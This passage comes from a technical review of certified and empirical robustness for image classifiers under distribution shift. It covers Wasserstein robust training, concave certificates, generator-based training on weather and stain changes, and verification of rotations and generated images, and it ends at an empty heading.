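For networks with one hidden layer, the robust training problem can be solved exactly. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024) start from a known way to make training convex. They fix a set of vectors before training. For each vector s, they include a copy of the input x if x·s ≥ 0 and a vector of zeros otherwise. The network's output is linear in the resulting features.

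With absolute error as the loss and plain distance as the cost, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius ε is

average absolute error + ε · (a norm of the weights).

A standard solver can find the global minimum. The formula is exact at every radius if the features and labels can take any real values.

However, the ball contains distributions of expanded features, not of original inputs, and a small change in an input can change its features a lot. Let x = (1, 0.01) and s = (0, 1). Lowering the second coordinate of x by 0.02 makes x·s negative, which replaces a copy of x in the features with zeros and so changes the features by more than 1. The ball also includes distributions over features that no input could produce. A radius in this space is therefore hard to translate into, for example, a limit on sensor error.

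Pallage and Lesage-Landry designed the method for regression tasks such as predicting the hourly energy use of buildings in Montréal. Their problems needed fewer than 300 neurons and fewer than 3,000 samples. They also prove bounds on the expected error for new data from the same distribution. The bounds shrink as the sample grows, but they assume limits on the data and weights, and Pallage and Lesage-Landry say the bounds may be difficult to use in practice.

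### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives bounds that hold at any budget and do not require a smooth loss. For each data point, the rate at distance t is the most that the loss can rise when the point moves by at most t. When the budget ε limits the average distance moved, the increase in worst-case loss is at most the value at ε of the smallest concave function that lies above every point's rate. The function has to be concave because an adversary can mix short moves with long ones and so reach any average of the values on the rate's graph.

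Suppose every input is correctly classified and lies 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The rate is 0 for distances below 0.5 and 1 for all others. The smallest concave function above it rises linearly from 0 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 0.5, so it equals 0.2 at ε = 0.1. The adversary can achieve this loss by moving a fifth of the inputs by 0.5 each. A gradient estimate would be 0 because the loss is flat around every input, and a Lipschitz bound would be infinite because the loss jumps at the decision boundary.

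The upper bound can also be very loose, because it applies the highest rate in the dataset to every point. If one input in 1,000 were 0.01 from the boundary, the bound at ε = 0.1 would rise from 0.2 to 1, even though moving that input across it would add only 0.001 to the error rate.

Exact rates usually cannot be computed for deep networks. Chu therefore bounds how much each layer's output can change and combines these bounds through the network. The result, called the adversarial score, is an upper bound on the exact rate. It is tighter than the Lipschitz bound for activations that level off, such as tanh and the sigmoid, but equal to it for networks built only from ReLUs and linear layers.

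The main test of the score used a small tanh network that predicts travel time to the centre of Madrid from two map coordinates. The score was well below the Lipschitz bound for budgets up to 0.001. An experiment on handwritten digits measured how the gap between training and test accuracy changes with network size, so it did not test the score as a certificate for image classifiers.

### From average loss to accuracy

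A bound on average cross-entropy gives a bound on accuracy, though often a weak one. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. If the worst-case average loss is 0.2, at most 0.2/0.69 = 29% of the inputs can be misclassified, so accuracy is at least 71%. The true worst-case accuracy may be much higher, because the adversary that raises the average loss most may use its budget to increase the loss on a few misclassified inputs. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* therefore treats worst-case classification error separately.

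Neither figure shows which inputs the network gets right. With 10,000 equally likely images and ρ = 0.04, an adversary who applies the entire allowed shift to one image can move it by a distance of 20, far enough to replace it with an unrelated picture. To know whether the result for one scan is stable, a doctor needs a certificate for that scan.

### Choosing the cost and the budget

A harmless change to an image can be larger in pixel distance than a harmful one. In a colour photograph of a speed-limit sign, 32 pixels on each side with values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image by 5.5 in Euclidean distance and leaves the number readable. Repainting eight pixels, which may be enough to turn a 3 into an 8, moves it by at most 4.9. A distance budget large enough to allow the brightening for every image would therefore also allow the altered number under its old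 label.

The dual bound allows other costs. Sinha and colleagues mention an infinite cost for changes outside a small region of the image, which would model an attacker who can only place a sticker. One could also measure distance between features instead of pixels, or describe the shift with a learned image generator. An engineer can test a proposed cost on pairs of photographs, checking whether it is lower for pairs that show the same sign in different light than for pairs that show different signs.

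An infinite transport cost for changing labels also fixes the class proportions. If 10% of one hospital's slides show tumours and 30% of another's do, no ball with a finite budget around one hospital's distribution contains the other's. Chu makes the cost of changing a label finite, so the ball can include such shifts.

One principled way to set the budget is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. In n dimensions, the radius this requires shrinks only as N^(−1/n) for N samples, a rate used by Bai and colleagues and by Chu. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this factor is 0.996, and halving it would take about 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. The problem is worse when labels are fixed, because a random sample rarely has exactly the true class proportions, and any mismatch puts it infinitely far from the true distribution.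 *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) has the same slow rate in its guarantee for learned optimisation algorithms, and notes that the radius can be conservative.

The guarantee can hold even when the ball doesn't contain the true distribution, as long as the worst-case loss over the ball exceeds the true loss for every model that training might choose. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves that a radius shrinking as N^(−1/2) achieves this for linear models that predict a quantile, such as the median. Quadrupling the data then halves the radius in any dimension. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

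These radii allow for the randomness of the sample but not for a later change in the population. An engineer with data from several hospitals could allow for such a change by measuring the distances between the hospitals' datasets and setting the radius above the largest. In high dimensions this estimate would be inflated, since even two samples from the same hospital lie far apart. Even so, a new hospital's data might fall outside the ball. In practice, Pallage and Lesage-Landry treat the radius as a setting to tune, and Sinha and colleagues first choose a penalty on distance and then calculate the radius it implies. A radius chosen either way can improve a network's predictions, but it gives no reason to expect that future data will stay inside the ball.

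## Experiments with models of weather, lighting and other natural change

Distance is a poor guide to which changes in a photograph are harmless, whether it limits changes to each image or to a whole distribution. The learned models of variation that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2020 do not rely on distance. Instead, a generative network G redraws a photograph under new conditions, and robust training searches over the network's input code δ rather than over pixels. Because δ has only two to eight numbers, the search space is far smaller than in pixel attacks.

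### Learning G from unpaired photographs

Photographs of the same scene in sunshine and in a blizzard are hard to obtain, so Robey and colleagues learn G from two collections of images, A in the original condition and B in the changed one. The images don't need to be paired across the collections or labeled. The images G(x, δ) should have the same distribution as the images in B when x is drawn at random from A and δ from a simple distribution.

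The experiments mostly use an image-translation network called MUNIT. Its encoders split each image into a content code, which should describe what the picture shows, and a style code, which should describe the conditions. The two image collections share one space of content codes but have separate decoders. To add snow to a sunny image, MUNIT keeps the content code, draws a new style code δ from a normal distribution, and passes both to the decoder for snowy images.

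The training loss has four parts. One requires that encoding and decoding an image returns the same image. Two more require that encoding a translated image returns the content and style codes that produced it. The last uses a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish translated images from real ones, and pushes the decoders to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. None of the four parts uses the label. Keeping the content code usually preserves the digit or road sign, but this isn't guaranteed. If the generator turned a 3 into an 8, the classifier would train on a wrongly labeled image.

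For robust training, the uncertainty set Δ contains all codes whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Only about 5% of eight-number codes sampled from a standard normal distribution fall in this set, so it excludes most of what MUNIT can generate, and the classifier may never train on the more unusual versions of the new condition.

### Three training algorithms

All three algorithms of Robey and colleagues train on generated images alongside the originals but differ in how they choose δ. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws several random values of δ for each image, usually three, and trains on all the generated images. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws ten and keeps the most harmful. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) uses gradient ascent on the loss with respect to δ, as PGD does with pixels, and therefore requires a differentiable G.

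MRT's search is weaker than a separate search for each image, because it compares total losses over a minibatch. It draws one code for every image, adds up the losses, repeats this ten times, and keeps the set of codes with the largest total. If the losses are independent and normally distributed, picking the worst of ten codes for each image would raise the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations. Picking the worst of ten sets for a minibatch of 64 would raise it by only about 0.2, since high and low losses mostly cancel in the total. MRT is thus close to random augmentation, which may explain why it and MDA never differ by more than three points in the paper's direct comparisons.

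Gradient search often produced a less robust network than random sampling in these experiments, although it is much stronger against pixel noise. On photographs of house numbers with a shift in brightness, increasing MAT's search from one step to ten lowered test accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%, while increasing MRT's random draws from one to ten raised it from 81.2% to 82.6%. Robey suggests in his thesis that gradient steps explore only the neighbourhood of their starting point, while random draws cover all of Δ. The choice of test probably matters too. The test photographs were not chosen to fool the network, so training on many conditions may help more than training on the worst one.

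### Road signs and house numbers

CURE-TSR is a collection of road-sign images with haze, snow, rain and colour loss at levels from 0 (none) to 5 (heaviest). Robey and colleagues learned G from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, then trained a classifier with MRT on labelled images at level 0. Ordinary training and PGD training had the advantage of labelled images at both levels. The table shows accuracy at level 5, which was absent from all the training data.

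| Change | Ordinary training | PGD training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Colour loss | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

MRT's lead over ordinary training is usually smaller under milder conditions. In level 3 snow, MRT scored 88.0% and ordinary training 86.5%. Robey also ran a version in which every method used the same images from levels 0 and 1. In that version, MRT's lead in snow grew from 1.6 points at level 2 to 15.6 points at level 5, where MRT scored 68.4% and ordinary training 52.8%.

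A learned G can also be useful on a new dataset. Using MRT with a brightness model G learned from German road signs raised accuracy on CURE-TSR's darkened signs from 47.6% to 73.0%, although G had never been trained on CURE-TSR images.

Two learned models can be chained to represent two changes at once:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ).

Robey and colleagues tested this on SVHN, the house-number dataset, with one model that brightens images and another that lowers their contrast. The training images were either dark or high in contrast, and the test images were both bright and low in contrast. MDA scored 49.9% and ordinary training 13.6%, little better than guessing among ten digits. When the test images were bright and high in contrast, the scores were 67.2% and 54.9%. Simple formulas can change brightness and contrast, so randomly rescaling the pixel values would have been a natural baseline,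 but this experiment compares MDA only with ordinary training.

The SVHN experiments use natural variation between photographs, which Robey and colleagues sorted by average pixel value and by the difference between the brightest and darkest pixels. In CURE-TSR, however, a program generated the haze and snow, and G learned to imitate them. The large gains at level 5 are therefore only indirect evidence about performance in real weather.

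### ImageNet-C and a doubtful baseline

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with computer-generated corruptions. Robey and colleagues used ten classes of objects to learn a separate G for each corruption, then trained and tested classifiers on 50 other classes. They compared MDA with ordinary training and with AugMix, which trains on randomly altered copies of each image.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
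|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.10% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.72% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.56% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

Random guessing among 50 equally common classes would score 2%, so AugMix is below chance in three rows. In those rows, the right class was among its top five answers for only 5% to 8% of images, also below the 10% expected by chance. AugMix doesn't use G, so a single network could have served for all five tests. It is hard to believe that a network could recognise 29.1% of foggy images but only 0.56% of brightened ones. A mistake in training or scoring, such as mismatched class numbers, is more likely.

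Those three rows therefore can't show that MDA beats AugMix. In the other two, AugMix won by 4.5 points in fog and MDA won by 6.5 points in frost. MDA had an advantage even in these two, because its G had learned from examples of the corruption used in the test. MDA's gains of 9 to 26 points over ordinary training don't depend on the AugMix results, though they benefit from the same extra information.

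The model-based methods also sometimes scored lower than ordinary training. On a shift from low to high contrast in SVHN, MAT scored 55.2% and ordinary training 55.9%. Robey reports larger shortfalls on SVHN in his thesis. For example, MAT scored 19.3% and ordinary training 33.3% on a brightness shift, and MDA scored 44.0% and ordinary training 50.0% on high-contrast images.

The loss in clean accuracy from model-based training is unknown. Robey and colleagues say that the classifier should do well on both unchanged and changed images, but their results tables cover only changed ones. The closest available result is for level 2 snow in the thesis, where MRT was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. This suggests no large loss for road signs, but it doesn't replace a measurement on clear images.

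### How good does G have to be?

To see how the quality of G affects the classifier, Robey and colleagues saved eight copies of a contrast model for SVHN at different points in its training, from 10 to 4,000 steps. They used MRT to train a classifier five times with each copy. The copy saved after 10 steps produced noise, and the classifiers trained with it did no better than an ordinary one. Later copies produced recognisable digits with altered contrast and led to more accurate classifiers.

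This supports the view that the gains come from what G has learned, and not just from adding images. But the experiment covers one kind of change on one dataset, and it uses the number of training steps as a proxy for realism. It doesn't establish how realistic a snow model must be before a classifier trained on it is safe to use on winter roads.

None of these results is a certificate, because the searches can miss harmful codes. Ten random draws, for example, have about a 60% chance of missing a harmful region that fills 5% of Δ. Even a proof over all of Δ would cover only what G can produce, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

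### Learning from several hospitals

Domain generalization is the problem of training a network on labelled data from several places or conditions, called domains, so that it works in a new one. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) apply a learned G to this problem. Their main example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection, collected from hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently.

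They make two assumptions. Every domain e must arise from the same underlying images through some function G(x, e), and this change must leave the relation between image and label intact. A tumour is then still a tumour under another hospital's stain. They call a classifier f G-invariant if f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every domain e and for all x outside a set of probability zero. Such a classifier has the same expected loss in every domain, so finding the one with the lowest worst-domain loss no longer requires an inner maximum:

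minimise E[loss(f(x), y)] subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every domain e.

Exactly equal predictions for an image and a restyled version of it are hard to enforce in a neural network, so the MBDG algorithm only requires the average distance between the two predictions to stay below a tolerance c. For each training image, it generates a version with a random new style and compares the network's outputs on the two. An adaptive weight enforces the limit, as in DALE. TRADES makes a similar comparison between an image and its attacked copy, whereas MDA gives the generated image the original label.

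A theorem limits how far the optimal value of the trainable problem can be from that of the ideal one. With high probability, the gap is at most

Lc + Cη + a term proportional to √(log N / N).

Here L measures how quickly the ideal value changes with the tolerance, η measures how well the network family can approximate other functions, C depends on how hard the constraints are to satisfy, and N is the number of examples. The gap is small if the tolerance is tight, the network is flexible and there are many examples.

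The theorem assumes access to the true G and to examples from the underlying distribution, before any hospital's equipment has altered them. In practice, the algorithm uses a learned G and pooled images from the training hospitals. The bound does not account for errors in G, and it applies to the value of an optimisation problem, so it does not certify accuracy at a new hospital.

Robey and colleagues tested MBDG on four benchmarks. FMoW is the satellite land-use task. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. The table gives accuracy on domains left out of training.

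| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best other baseline | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 73.3% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| FMoW | 51.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| PACS | 83.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| ColoredMNIST | 36.7% | 40.7% | 68.5% |

MBDG's gain on PACS comes almost entirely from sketches, where it scored 85.2% and ordinary training scored 74.8%. On the other three domains, MBDG averaged 85.6% and ordinary training averaged 85.7%. On paintings, MBDG was 2.6 points behind ordinary training.

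ColoredMNIST violates the assumption about labels because the relation between colour and label changes between domains. MBDG still did well because G could recolour a red 5 green, and the constraint then forced the same prediction for both images. Using the generated images only as extra training data gave 48.3% accuracy, and a fixed penalty on disagreement gave 58.1%, so the adaptive constraint accounts for much of the improvement.

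Invariance can also reduce accuracy. A classifier that ignores colour can score at most 75% on ColoredMNIST, because some of the labels are deliberately wrong. On data where colour matches the label 90% of the time, a classifier that relied on colour would score 90%. Ignoring colour therefore lowers accuracy by at least 15 points on that data, but it protects the classifier when the relationship between colour and label is reversed.

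### Stronger baselines on Camelyon17

The 21-point gain on Camelyon17 is the most impressive of these results, but the baseline of 73.3% for ordinary training is unstable, with a reported spread of 9.9 points. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a comparison of many networks, reports that networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs per network did not remove this variation.

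Much of MBDG's gain may come from varying the colours of the images. Robey and colleagues attribute the gain to the learned model's changes in colour and brightness. MBDG still did well when they replaced the learned model with standard image alterations, including random colour changes, though the learned model did best. *Feature contamination* (2024) excludes MBDG from the baselines it selects from this dataset's public leaderboard, as one of several methods with custom, task-specific data augmentation. By that standard, the fairest comparison for MBDG is with methods that vary the stain colours directly, and ordinary training is a weak comparison.

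Pretraining on large image collections has since closed most of the gap without any G. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) fine-tunes a large version of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. With three of the four optimiser settings, the network reached between 95.9% and 96.7% at the new hospital, slightly above MBDG. With the fourth, plain stochastic gradient descent, it reached only 83.2%, so a poor choice of optimiser could make a pretrained baseline look much weaker than it is. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) finds that all the pretrained networks it tested exceed 90% on Camelyon17, and calls the task relatively easy.

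These comparisons do not isolate the effect of G, because the networks differ in size and pretraining data as well as in method. A fair test would fine-tune the same pretrained network with and without a learned G. Little accuracy is left to gain on Camelyon17, so a harder dataset would be more informative.

### A diffusion model as G

Image generators have improved greatly since MUNIT. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to draw ImageNet objects under 14 changes, including snow, rain, fog, sandstorms and several artistic styles. For each class and change, they train a small addition to the generator's weights and multiply it by an adjustable scale s. At s = 0 the image is unchanged, and a larger s makes the change stronger, such as heavier snow. They apply the addition only in the last 75% of the denoising steps, which largely preserves the object's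 shape.

Strong changes can destroy the object, so the label may no longer be correct, as with MUNIT. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the images with two other pretrained networks. On a hand-labelled sample, the filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of those that did. Human raters later found that about 1% of the benchmark's images did not show the intended class.

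The failure point of an image is the smallest scale s at which the classifier gets it wrong. It is similar to a radius, but it is not certified, because the benchmark tests only a few scales and one sequence of generated images. Failures in snow built up gradually, while many cartoon images failed together at about s = 1.5. The ranking of classifiers could also depend on the scale. One vision transformer resisted slight changes towards a painting style better than its rivals did, but it resisted strong changes less well.

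To compare generated weather with real weather, Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary photographs from OOD-CV, a dataset that also has real weather photographs for testing. The classifier's accuracy on generated weather stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and then fell, most sharply in fog. Even at the strongest setting, it was higher than on the real weather photographs. They attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality, but a generator that makes weather too mild could produce the same result.

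The benchmark mainly tests classifiers that were not trained against this G, so it shows how much robustness comes from pretraining alone. The score is the increase in a classifier's errors caused by the changes, divided by the same increase for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so lower is better. The table compares the same transformer design after different kinds of pretraining.

| Pretraining | Relative increase in errors |
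|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet images | 0.926 |
| A larger labelled collection | 0.722 |
| ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 0.732 |
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo v3) | 0.669 |
| ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 0.636 |

Pretraining without labels, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, reduced the measure by up to 31%, with no extra images and no model of weather. A modern training recipe for a transformer of similar size reduced it to 0.610.

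In a side experiment, Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on generated images. This improved its accuracy by more than 10% on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks, cartoons and other renditions. The result is better evidence for a learned G than a test on G's own images, because the test images came from elsewhere. But ResNet-50 is an old design, and the experiment doesn't show whether the strongest pretrained networks would gain as much.

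## Certificates for image transformations and generated images

A proof has to cover every setting of an image change, unlike a search over weather codes. Bound propagation can do this once the change is expressed as bounds that a verifier can use. The bounds for rotations and shifts start from a formula, and those for snow and fog start from a trained generator.

### Rotations, shifts and interpolation

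To rotate an image through an angle θ, software works out where each pixel of the new image came from in the old one. With coordinates measured from the centre, the pixel at (u, v) came from

(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ).

This point usually falls between four pixels, so the software blends their values p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁. If the point lies a fraction s across the square between them and a fraction t up it, the usual rule, bilinear interpolation, gives

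(1 − s)(1 − t)p₀₀ + s(1 − t)p₁₀ + (1 − s)t p₀₁ + st p₁₁.

Both s and t depend on θ through sines and cosines. When the source point crosses into the next square, the formula switches to other pixels and the curve has a kink. In an image 32 pixels wide, a corner pixel lies about 22 pixels from the centre. As θ runs from −30° to 30°, its source point travels along an arc of about 23 pixels, so the curve has many kinks.

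The simplest way to represent the rotated images for a verifier is to give the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges don't capture how the pixels change together. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 1 and 0, forming a thin bright line, and the image shifts right by δ, which is between 0 and 1 pixel. The middle pixel becomes 1 − δ and the right-hand one δ, so they always add up to 1. With separate ranges, each can be anything from 0 to 1, so their sum can be anything from 0 to 2. A verifier that has only these ranges can't prove that the line stays visible.

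DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, bounds each pixel by two linear functions of the transformation's parameters. In the shift example these functions are exact, and the verifier can derive that the sum is constant. Under rotation, a pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes, so DeepG samples angles and fits a line just below the sampled values. It then calculates how far the curve could fall below the line between samples and lowers the line by that amount. This gives a valid lower bound for every angle in the range, and DeepG computes the upper bound the same way.

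Interpolation limits how wide that range can usefully be. As the bright line shifts from 0 to 2 pixels, the right-hand pixel brightens from 0 to 1 and then darkens to 0 again. No straight line fits this rise and fall closely. Splitting the range at δ = 1 makes the bounds exact again, but the verifier must then solve two problems.

### Camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre

In MetaRoom, a benchmark in the annual verification competition, the camera moves instead of the image. The networks assign one of 20 labels to indoor images of 32 × 56 pixels, which a program renders from a dense 3D point cloud. Each pixel shows the nearest point in its line of sight, so its colour can change abruptly when the camera moves slightly.

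Ladner and colleagues give example radii of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) for movement along one axis and 0.00025 degrees for rotation about another. At these sizes, the three best tools in 2026 each resolved 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to 6. But a verifier would need 500 proofs for every picture to cover one centimetre of camera travel with ranges this narrow.

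MetaRoom gives the verifier separate ranges for each pixel. If these ranges contain every view from the permitted camera positions, a proof covers all those views. The ranges also contain pictures that no camera position would produce, so the six counterexamples may not correspond to real views.

Statistical certificates can cover larger changes. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies average accuracy when a population of images shifts, and measures the shift by the parameters of a transformation instead of by pixels. It warns that measures of shift fixed in advance may not suit harder cases such as weather patterns or facial expressions.

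### A generator inside the verified network

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a learned generator define the change. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns from pairs of images that show the same thing before and after the change. For an image x it predicts a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the code that describes the change, and then draws

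G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)).

At z = 0, the generator produces a typical version of the change. The uncertainty set contains every z of size at most δ, so δ is measured in standard deviations.

The original image x stays fixed during a proof, so feeding the generator's output into the classifier gives a single network that takes only z as input and outputs class scores. If a verifier proves that the correct class has the highest score for every z in the set, the classifier is right on every image the generator can produce from x with those values of z.

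Image generators often end in sigmoids, which are hard to verify. These functions, of the form 1/(1 + e^(−v)), keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. A generator of handwritten digits has 784 of them, and one for CIFAR-10 has 3,072. A verifier can split a ReLU into two cases that are exactly linear, but a sigmoid is curved, so linear bounds always leave a gap. Earlier verifiers computed these bounds only once and could not continue if the bounds were too loose for a proof.

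### Refinement from false counterexamples

Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where a failed proof shows they matter. They start with two straight lines around every sigmoid and run a verifier on the result. A proof at this stage is already valid for the real network, because the lines allow everything the network can do and more.

If the verifier reports a counterexample instead, the algorithm checks it against the true sigmoids. Suppose the input v of one sigmoid ranges from −2 to 2. At v = 0 the starting lines allow any output from 0.33 to 0.67, although the true output is 0.5. A counterexample with v = 0 and an output of 0.65 is therefore spurious. To exclude it, the algorithm adds an upper bound with a bend at v = 0:

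output ≤ 0.5 + 0.19v for v ≤ 0, and output ≤ 0.5 + 0.25v for v > 0.

Both pieces lie on or above the curve, so the bound is valid, and the verifier can treat the bend like the kink of a ReLU. It then tries again, repeating the loop until it finds a proof or a counterexample that matches every true sigmoid, or until time runs out.

The first round adds at most 30 such bends, and the limit doubles in each later round. Wu and colleagues also tried precise bounds for all the sigmoids from the start, which was much slower.

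They measured the largest δ that each version of the verifier could prove for each of 100 correctly classified images per pair of networks, allowing up to 20 minutes per attempt. For digits under a learned shear, which slants them, linear bounds alone reached an average δ of 0.08 to 0.10, depending on the networks. Branch and bound without refinement reached 0.11 to 0.14, and refinement raised this to 0.12 to 0.16. For fog on CIFAR-10 images, refinement reached 0.17 to 0.29. Most of the gain over linear bounds came from branch and bound, since refinement increased the largest provable δ by only 5% to 13%. Proofs at the largest δ took 58 to 192 seconds on average with refinement, and 8 to 76 seconds without it.

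The loop also helps with ordinary pixel noise, raising the number of images proved robust from 57 to 96 on one nine-layer sigmoid network.

The next table shows how many of 100 images the full method certified for ordinarily trained classifiers, with the average running time in brackets.

| Images | Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 (3.4 s) | 96 (5.0 s) | 89 (13.7 s) |
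| Digits | Contrast | 90 (5.9 s) | 85 (11.1 s) | 74 (51.0 s) |
| Digits | Scale | 95 (8.0 s) | 84 (30.8 s) | 3 (122.7 s) |
| Digits | Shear | 76 (21.4 s) | 4 (102.6 s) | 0 (135.6 s) |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 (38.6 s) | 11 (80.1 s) | 1 (177.9 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 (3.2 s) | 96 (5.2 s) | 86 (18.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 (34.3 s) | 64 (69.1 s) | 11 (256.0 s) |

Changes that move the strokes of a digit are much harder to certify than changes in brightness or contrast.

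All these sets are small compared with the range of images the generator can produce. Even if the code were a single number, a random code would fall within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean only 8% of the time, and within 0.5 only 38% of the time. These percentages are lower when the code contains more numbers.

### Proofs after different kinds of training

Wu and colleagues also used the shear generator to compare four ways of training a digit classifier. Invariant risk minimisation trains a classifier to rely on features that predict the label equally well in several training environments. MDA, as in the weather experiments, adds generated images to the training set. The certified shares are calculated on 500 images that each classifier got right before the change.

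| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on generated images | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

MDA did best by a wide margin and lost only 0.7 points of clean accuracy, though it was the only method whose training accounted for shear. Accuracy on sampled images is a poor guide to how much can be certified. The classifiers in the two middle rows were almost equally accurate on generated images, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified twice as large a share for the PGD-trained one.

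The team that develops Marabou, the verifier Wu and colleagues used, turned the shear experiment into a competition benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the same construction, a generator joined to a digit classifier, with a ball of codes around the mean as the uncertainty set. In 2026 six tools decided all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, proved 53 of the 64.

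The benchmark is therefore solved, but it uses small digit images. In 2022 Wu and colleagues could not verify classifiers as large as the standard ResNets. A larger generator also makes verification harder, because the verifier has to propagate bounds through the generator as well as the classifier.

### Noise that follows the data

A generator needs examples of the change it should imitate. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead take the directions of change from ordinary training data. For each image, they find the 500 nearest neighbours and calculate the directions in which these vary most. In photographs of faces, moving along such directions can open the mouth, alter the smile or change the skin tone.

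The method then works like ordinary randomized smoothing, except that the noise's standard deviation along each of these directions is σ times that of the neighbours. Dividing the coordinate along each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation makes the noise equal in all directions, so the usual smoothing formula gives a radius r. In the original coordinates, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid. If r = 1.5 and the neighbours have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction and 0.2 along another, the ellipsoid extends 4.5 from its centre along the first and 0.3 along the second.

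The ellipsoid has no width in directions outside the span of the neighbours. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions, and 500 neighbours span at most 500 of them. A change to a single pixel, however small, will therefore almost always fall outside the certificate.

A second restriction, which matters more in practice, is that the proof keeps the noise distribution fixed at the one calculated for the original image x. If the system received only a changed image, it would look up that image's own neighbours, use different noise, and might give a different answer. Sun and colleagues removed a similar restriction in their dual smoothing by also certifying the choice of noise level. The ellipsoid certificate has no such step, so it guarantees that the voting rule built for x is stable around x, but not that the system's answer will stay the same when it builds a new rule for each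 input.

Niazi and colleagues tested the method on detecting smiles in celebrity portraits, labelling every pixel of a face, and classifying ImageNet pictures from concept activations instead of pixels. The table gives certified accuracy on 100 test examples under noise that is equal in all directions and under noise that follows the data.

| σ | Smiles, equal | Smiles, data-shaped | Face pixels, equal | Face pixels, data-shaped | Concepts, equal | Concepts, data-shaped |
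|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.10 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.50 | 45.0% | 92.0% | 26.9% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| 1.00 | 45.0% | 86.0% | 27.0% | 67.8% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

The 45% for smiles comes from a network that answers "no smile" every time. The very large differences between the two methods are hard to interpret because the same σ means different amounts of noise in each. In one ImageNet example at σ = 1, equal noise moved the concept vector by 90.27 and data-shaped noise moved it by 5.15. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this and also compared the methods using noise of matched size. Those comparisons suggest that keeping to the neighbours' directions is an important part of the advantage of data-shaped noise.

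For the two classification tasks, these figures include every correct prediction with a certified radius above zero. With 100 noisy copies per image, a vote of 66 to 34 is enough for a radius above zero, and a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.5σ.

The method also assumes that images with similar pixel values show similar things. This is reasonable for portraits in which the eyes and mouth are always in the same place, but less reasonable for ordinary photographs, where moving an object a few pixels can change the pixel values greatly. When the smile detector was trained only on faces without some attribute, such as glasses, and its neighbours were drawn only from such faces, certified accuracy fell on faces with that attribute, though many predictions could still be certified.

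### Changes described in words

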